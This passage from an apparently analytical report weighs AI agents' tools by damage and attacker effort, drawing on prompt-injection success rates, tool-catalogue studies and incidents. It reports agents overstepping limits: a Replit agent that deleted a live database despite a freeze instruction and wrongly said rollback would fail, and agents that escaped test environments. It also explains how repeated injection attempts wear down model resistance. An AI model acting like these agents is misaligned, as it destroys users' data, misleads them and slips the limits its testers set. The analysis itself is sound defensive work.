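The calculations so far assume that a model is equally likely to follow any planted instruction. If models are more likely to refuse calls that would do more damage, damage and effort rise together even without confirmations. Suppose three tools have damage grades of 1, 3 and 5, and it takes an average of one, three and five attempts, respectively, to get the model to misuse them. The ratio of damage to effort is then 1 for every tool, so a wasted search gets the same score as a fraudulent payment.

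This result is reasonable for an attacker who gets one attempt, since the payment does five times the damage but is a fifth as likely to succeed, but it is misleading for an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose one attempt succeeds 5% of the time for a false draft and 1% of the time for a payment. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success after 100 attempts is 99% for the draft and 63% for the payment, and after 500 it exceeds 99% for both. By then, the model's extra resistance to payments barely affects whether the attacker succeeds, and the main difference between the tools is the damage they do.

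The evidence for such a link is mixed. On all four models in *IterInject*, attacks meant to do direct harm took more tries than attacks meant to steal data. Anthropic manually reviewed the successful attacks in its browser test and found that all were in "low-severity" scenarios. This fits the idea that models guard dangerous actions better, but the card doesn't say how many of the 110 scenarios were low-severity.

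The much larger 2025 contest points the other way. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* separates attacks that a user typed in directly from those that arrived in outside material:

| What the attacker obtained | Direct | Planted in outside material |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |

The models resisted prohibited actions best when a user asked for them and worst when the request was in planted text. The planted-text results are the relevant ones for an owner worried about prompt injection, and in those attacks the attackers succeeded most often with prohibited actions, which include misusing a tool. However, the categories group attacks by kind of harm, not severity, and a prohibited action can be trivial.

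Attack success also varies with the kind of agent. Dziemian and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that call tools such as shopping or banking functions, 3.13% against those that operate a graphical interface and 2.51% against coding agents. Most models were easiest to attack through tool calls, but Opus 4.5 was easiest to attack through a graphical interface. How often an agent obeys an attacker therefore depends on the combination of model and task, so an owner can't reuse one model's correction for each tool on another model.

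To settle the question, experimenters would need to vary only how much harm the requested call would do, keeping the model, the task and the place of the planted text the same. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's ordinary work, and left it to later research to vary this.

### Measuring effort again, or leaving it out

One response is to measure effort again for each model. The owner would run a current set of attacks against the agent's own tools and safeguards whenever the model, tools or safeguards changed. This is the only way to find out whether a new model or filter has made the agent harder to misuse.

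Measuring an attack's success rate takes many trials, and the result soon goes out of date. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 trials in a row without a success. For the office agent's six tools, that comes to 1,794 trials, which still don't measure how often a better attacker would succeed. Anthropic released an upgraded model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), ten weeks after publishing its results for Fable 5.1.

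The other response is to assume that an attacker can get the model to misuse any tool, and to rank the tools by damage alone. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. In its *FrontierBreach* test, PromptArmor, which sells AI security, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. A ranking by damage alone stays valid when the model changes, and a payment tool can't move down the list just because the model resisted most attacks in one test.

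The objection is that this treats a model that follows one planted instruction in a thousand like one that follows half of them. An owner who ignored the difference would have no reason to pay for the safer model, even though it might prevent most attacks by people who try only once.

Both concerns can be met by taking obedience out of the tools' weights and recording it once for the whole agent, with the date, the attacker and the number of attempts. That record can help the company choose a model, but it doesn't affect the ranking of tools. Limits that the software enforces belong in the damage grade, because a payment tool that can't send more than $500 a day can do less harm, however obedient the model is. Confirmations can still break ties between equally damaging tools. In the office agent, send_email and transfer_funds both have a damage grade of 5, but send_email ranks first, whichever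 model the company uses, because it runs without a confirmation.

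## Observations of deployed agents and reports of incidents

Experiments can show how often an attack on a tool works, but finding out how many agents have that tool and how often they call it requires looking at agents in use. In early 2026 one researcher counted the tools that developers publish and download, and Anthropic rated the calls that agents made while working for its customers.

### What 177,000 tools can do

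In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) searched for MCP servers on GitHub, where programmers share code, and on Smithery, a directory of such servers. Stein found 73,338 candidates, then removed duplicates, projects that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that were not real servers or did not clearly describe their tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools by what they do directly:

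- Perception tools read data, for example by searching the web.
- Reasoning tools analyse or plan, like a calculator.
- Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

The model also classified each server by whether it gives access to a narrow environment, such as one ticket seller's service, or a general one, such as a web browser. Fourteen people trained in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's first classification 81% of the time. Six experts agreed with its classification of environments as narrow or general 72% of the time, not much better than chance.

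| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Any kind, in a general environment | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Half of the published tools only read and 36% are action tools, but action tools make up 65% of downloads. If an action tool weighs 1 and every other tool 0, the average weight is therefore 0.36 for published tools and 0.65 for downloads. Judging agents by the published tools alone would make them seem much more passive than they are.

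Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% for servers published by registered companies. Most of the growth came from tools that operate a browser or a whole computer, which are the hardest to score.

Download counts only roughly indicate how much servers are used. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records. The records omit remote servers and chatbots' ready-made connections, and a developer who sets up the same server on ten new machines can add ten downloads. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers try out. Software and IT tools made up 90% of downloads but 80% of the uses that Smithery recorded, so the download counts probably overrepresent programmers somewhat.

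A bigger problem for weighting a single tool is that Stein counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, because developers download servers rather than individual tools. An email server with nine tools that read and one that deletes adds one "use" of deletion for every nine of reading, even if no agent ever deletes a message. The 65% therefore describes the tools available to agents rather than what agents do with them.

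### Borrowing a grade from an occupation

To rate each tool's stakes, Stein used a survey behind O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The survey asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and money, and scores the answers from 0 to 100. Stein used a language model to match each tool to a task, then gave the tool the rating of the occupation that does the task. Ratings above 75 count as high stakes and those below 50 as low.

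Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as running computer systems. Finance is the exception, with more tools than expected for such a high-stakes field.

These occupation ratings have the same appeal as SAP's list of feared attacks, since they come from people who know the work. But an occupation's rating is only a rough measure of a tool's stakes. Stein notes that medical tools typically process images and don't authorise prescriptions, so the rating overstates their stakes. The rating can also understate the stakes, as with one server in the low-stakes group that can grade students in bulk, where a wrong grade might matter a lot to the student. Stein also omits the numbers from the stakes axis of the chart because their absolute values mean little. They may put occupations in order, but adding them up would be a mistake.

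The number of servers with any payment tool rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold increase roughly matched the 36-fold growth in the total number of published tools over the same period. About 8% of servers now have a payment tool, so an owner who connected ten servers at random would have a better than even chance of including one that can handle payments.

### What agents do with their tools

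Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the tool calls agents made rather than the catalogues of tools available to them. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if the action goes wrong) to 10 (could do substantial harm). It also rated how independently the agent was acting, from 1 to 10. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their ratings.

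Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

The 0.8% is only partly reassuring. It is a share of calls, about 8,000 in the sample, and the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher. If an agent completes each task by editing a file 199 times and then emailing the result to a customer, only 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, but every task includes one. Nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where long runs of small edits are normal.

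Anthropic also couldn't link separate calls into sessions. If an agent read a private message and then sent it to a stranger, the two calls would appear in the data as unrelated events. Ratings of this kind therefore can't show how often agents combine tools in dangerous ways.

The ratings for particular groups of calls don't always match the weights that other researchers chose in advance:

| What the agent was doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
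|---|---|---|
| Building hidden routes for stealing access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Showing patients' medical records to users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing bug fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Claude rated showing medical records as twice as risky as trading cryptocurrency. RiskGate ranks them the other way, assigning 0 to reading anything and 4 to moving money. Some of the difference may come from the setting, since Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real and believes that many of the apparent key thefts were security tests. But the two scales also differ on whether disclosing private information is a harm at all, and counting more calls would not resolve that difference.

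Multiplying Anthropic's risk and autonomy ratings, a method similar to the Cloud Security Alliance's, gives 13.9 for moving reactive chemicals and 12.9 for sending meeting reminders. Few laboratory managers would accept such similar scores for these two tasks. Anthropic describes its ratings as comparative indicators, not precise measurements, and these scores show why the distinction matters.

### Adding frequency to a weight

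Manadhata and Wing's metric ignores how often anyone uses a method. For attacks this is mostly sensible, because an attacker may need to call a payment tool only once, even if its owner never uses it. For mistakes it is a serious omission, because each call is another chance for something to go wrong. If n is the number of calls to a tool in a month, e the chance that a call goes wrong and d the damage when it does, then:

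expected accidental harm = Σ n × e × d, over all the agent's tools

Suppose the office agent sends 200 emails and makes two payments a month, and one call in 1,000 to either tool goes wrong. If a misdirected email costs $50 on average and a wrong payment costs $5,000, the expected loss from each tool is $10 a month, because a wrong payment costs 100 times as much but the agent makes payments a hundredth as often.

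The risk of an attack through send_email or transfer_funds depends much more on how often the agent reads outside text than on how often it calls those tools, since each message it opens might contain a planted instruction. An owner would therefore need separate weights for mistakes and attacks, with only the weight for mistakes rising with the tool's own use.

The owner could also use call logs to identify tools the employee would hardly miss, which damage grades don't show. If the agent hasn't called delete_file in six months, the owner can remove it with almost no loss to the employee, and an attacker can no longer misuse it.

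Logs can also improve the effort grades by recording whether people still check the agent's actions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have to approve each action unless they change the settings. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

If the employees using the office agent behaved like this, the effort grade of 3 for transfer_funds would apply only in sessions where they still give approvals. With approvals off in 20% of sessions, the tool's average weight would be 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.67 = 2.33. At 40%, it would be 3.00, the same as for read_email. The tool's ranking would change because the employees had grown used to the agent, even though its tools had stayed the same.

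The comparison is rough, since approving an edit to a program is less serious than approving a payment. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which means many of them were still attentive. But an interruption helps only if the person reacts before the harm is done, and a payment or an email goes out at once.

### A deleted database and no attacker

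In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business SaaStr, spent 12 days building a program with a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day, according to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted a live company database, although he had told it to freeze all changes. In a post reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable".

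Nobody attacked the agent, so attacker effort does not apply. A strict reading of the metric might have excluded the tool, because perhaps no outsider could write anything the agent read or log in to give it instructions.

An owner who scored the agent anyway would have needed a substitute for effort. Treating a login as an obstacle gives 5/3 = 1.67, which is a low score for a tool that can wipe a database. The login keeps strangers out but doesn't prevent mistakes by an agent that is already logged in. The rules for the office agent work better because they give an effort grade of 1 to any tool that runs without confirmation. Under those rules, the database tool would have scored 5.00, at the top of the list.

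But an owner could easily have counted the freeze as a safeguard and raised the effort grade to 3. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and the agent could still delete the database after receiving it. A score is only useful here if whoever sets it distinguishes actions the software blocks from actions the model has been told not to take.

It was also unclear how bad the damage was. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but that he then recovered the data manually. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback that covers database changes but mentions only the development environment, where programmers try things out. On the office agent's scale, the deletion would rate a 5 if the agent was right and a 3 if the data was recoverable. Because Lemkin recovered the data, an owner who asked the agent how reversible its tool was would have got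 the wrong grade.

A researcher who later used incident records to set grades could make the same mistake. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, refers to "permanent data loss". An AI system wrote at least part of the entry, and Fortune's account contradicts it.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation is the most interesting change for scoring because it can reduce the damage the agent's tools can do without removing any of them. Deleting a development database does little harm. This improvement would not change a count of the agent's tools, but it would lower their damage grades if the owner based those grades on the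 data each tool can reach.

### An AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the exchange's own account of how they did it:

1. In June an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were.
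2. In September they offered another engineer a job at a company that did not exist, and sent him a coding test that contained malicious software.
3. On 20 October they used his computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers out of the wallets.

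The hackers emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes. They were still taking funds nearly four hours after the first theft, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

It is hard to say how much the AI tool contributed. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI tool. He considers the other steps conventional, including the fake recruiter and an overly broad deployment permission, and says "none of it required a model". If he is right, the attackers might have reached the two developers' computers without the AI tool.

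*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) gives AI a larger role in its headline, which attributes the hack to "vibe coding", or having an AI write a program from a description. The engineer in the June incident wanted to install an AI coding tool, but he clicked on a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a popular program for installing software. A fake copy of almost any other program he wanted might have worked equally well for the attackers.

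Neither Constantin nor Segal specifies what the internal AI tool was allowed to do, so any score involves guesswork. Suppose it could run commands on colleagues' computers, which deserves a damage grade of 5. Strangers could not use it, and a required login has an effort grade of 3 on the scale for the two mail servers. The ratio of damage to effort is 1.67, well below the 3.00 of an office agent's mail reader. A security team checking tools from the highest score to the lowest would have reached the AI tool late.

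Dividing by effort works worst in cases like this, where the potential loss is largest. The attackers spent five months getting in because billions of dollars were within reach, and a login that would put off someone looking for a quick profit barely mattered. This fits Allodi and Massacci's data, which suggest that attackers do extra work when the reward is high.

Unlike in a prompt injection, the attackers in the theft controlled an employee's computer, so the AI tool may have had no way to distinguish them from the employee. A request for confirmation would have appeared on a screen they controlled. For the office agent, that would be as bad as having employees who click "yes" to everything, though confirmation on a separate phone would still be an obstacle. An effort grade therefore has to specify what access the attacker starts with.

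Grading the damage is no easier. The AI tool helped the attackers reach two computers, but the theft also required stolen credentials and the signing service. Someone grading the tool by its direct effect would have written "access to a colleague's computer". They would have found the wallets only by tracing what that computer could reach. The score in money would then have been $6.3 billion divided by 3, or $2.1 billion, which would put the tool at the top of almost any list.

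However, the same sum would have applied to every other link in the chain, including the job-seeking engineer's laptop. A score like this directs attention to the end of the chain more than to the AI tool. For example, a cap on how much the signing service releases in an hour would limit the loss however the attackers got in.

### Agents that left their test environments

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported that December. These incidents matter for scoring because the agents gained access their testers had not meant to give them.

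A careful scorer would give a command shell in a sealed test environment a damage grade of 1, since it can only damage files that nobody needs. If the agent escapes the environment, its shell can affect systems that the scorer never listed or counted in the total.

Removing a tool may not cut off an agent's access to the network, because the agent may have another route. Manadhata and Wing's theorems don't rule this out.

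An agent can also write a small program to do something that none of its tools can do. Stein concedes that monitoring public tools will stop being useful if agents build their own as they need them. An owner's private list of tools has the same limitation.

Such a case may involve no outside attacker or planted text. The closest equivalent to attacker effort is how hard it is for the agent to escape its environment, which depends on the agent's skill. A model's successor may therefore escape a test environment that held the earlier model, even if the environment hasn't changed.

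The metric may still help if the scorer treats the agent as the attacker and scores the test environment instead of the agent's tools. The environment is ordinary software, which is what Manadhata and Wing designed the metric for.

Suppose the environment has one service that fetches external software packages and another that keeps logs, and the agent can call both without special rights. If the package service runs as root and the logging service runs as an ordinary user, they score 5/1 = 5 and 3/1 = 3. Running the package service as an ordinary user would lower its score to 3 and give an agent that breaks into it less power over the machine. The testers would still have to find every service the agent can reach.

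### What incident reports leave out

These cases became public because the losses were large, the companies were well known or the person affected wrote about what happened. Lemkin posted about his experiment during it. An employee whose agent deletes a spreadsheet may tell nobody, and Segal points out that an engineer who ran malicious software during a job interview has a strong reason to stay silent. Reports also seldom mention the agents that had the same tools and did no harm, so nobody can work out from them how likely a tool is to cause an incident. Anthropic's sample, by contrast, covers nearly a million calls but has no record of which ones did damage.

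The details can be unreliable even in well-covered cases. NDTV reports in its summary that Replit's agent deleted a code base, but the post it reproduces from Masad refers to a production database. The difference affects the damage grade, because programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, while a database may have no recent copy. In the Binance case, Landymore says the follow-up interview took place over text, whereas Constantin reports a video call with the supposed chief executive.

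The size of the loss can also change over time. By 3 November, $2.85 billion of the stolen Binance funds, about 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted. The damage could be $6.3 billion or closer to $3.5 billion, depending on when it is measured and how much of the frozen money is returned.

Hindsight bias is the hardest problem to correct. A grader who knows that an agent deleted a database will give its database tool a 5, and one who knows about the theft will trace the path from the AI tool to the wallets. The scores here for Replit and Binance have this flaw because their grades were chosen after the outcomes were known.

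A fairer test would have graders score many agents from a description of their tools, credentials and safeguards on a given date, without knowing which agents later did harm. Most of the agents would need to have had no incidents. If the harmful agents scored clearly higher than the rest, the weights would have some value as a warning. Companies have the records for such a test, but they would also have to share the records of agents that had no incidents.
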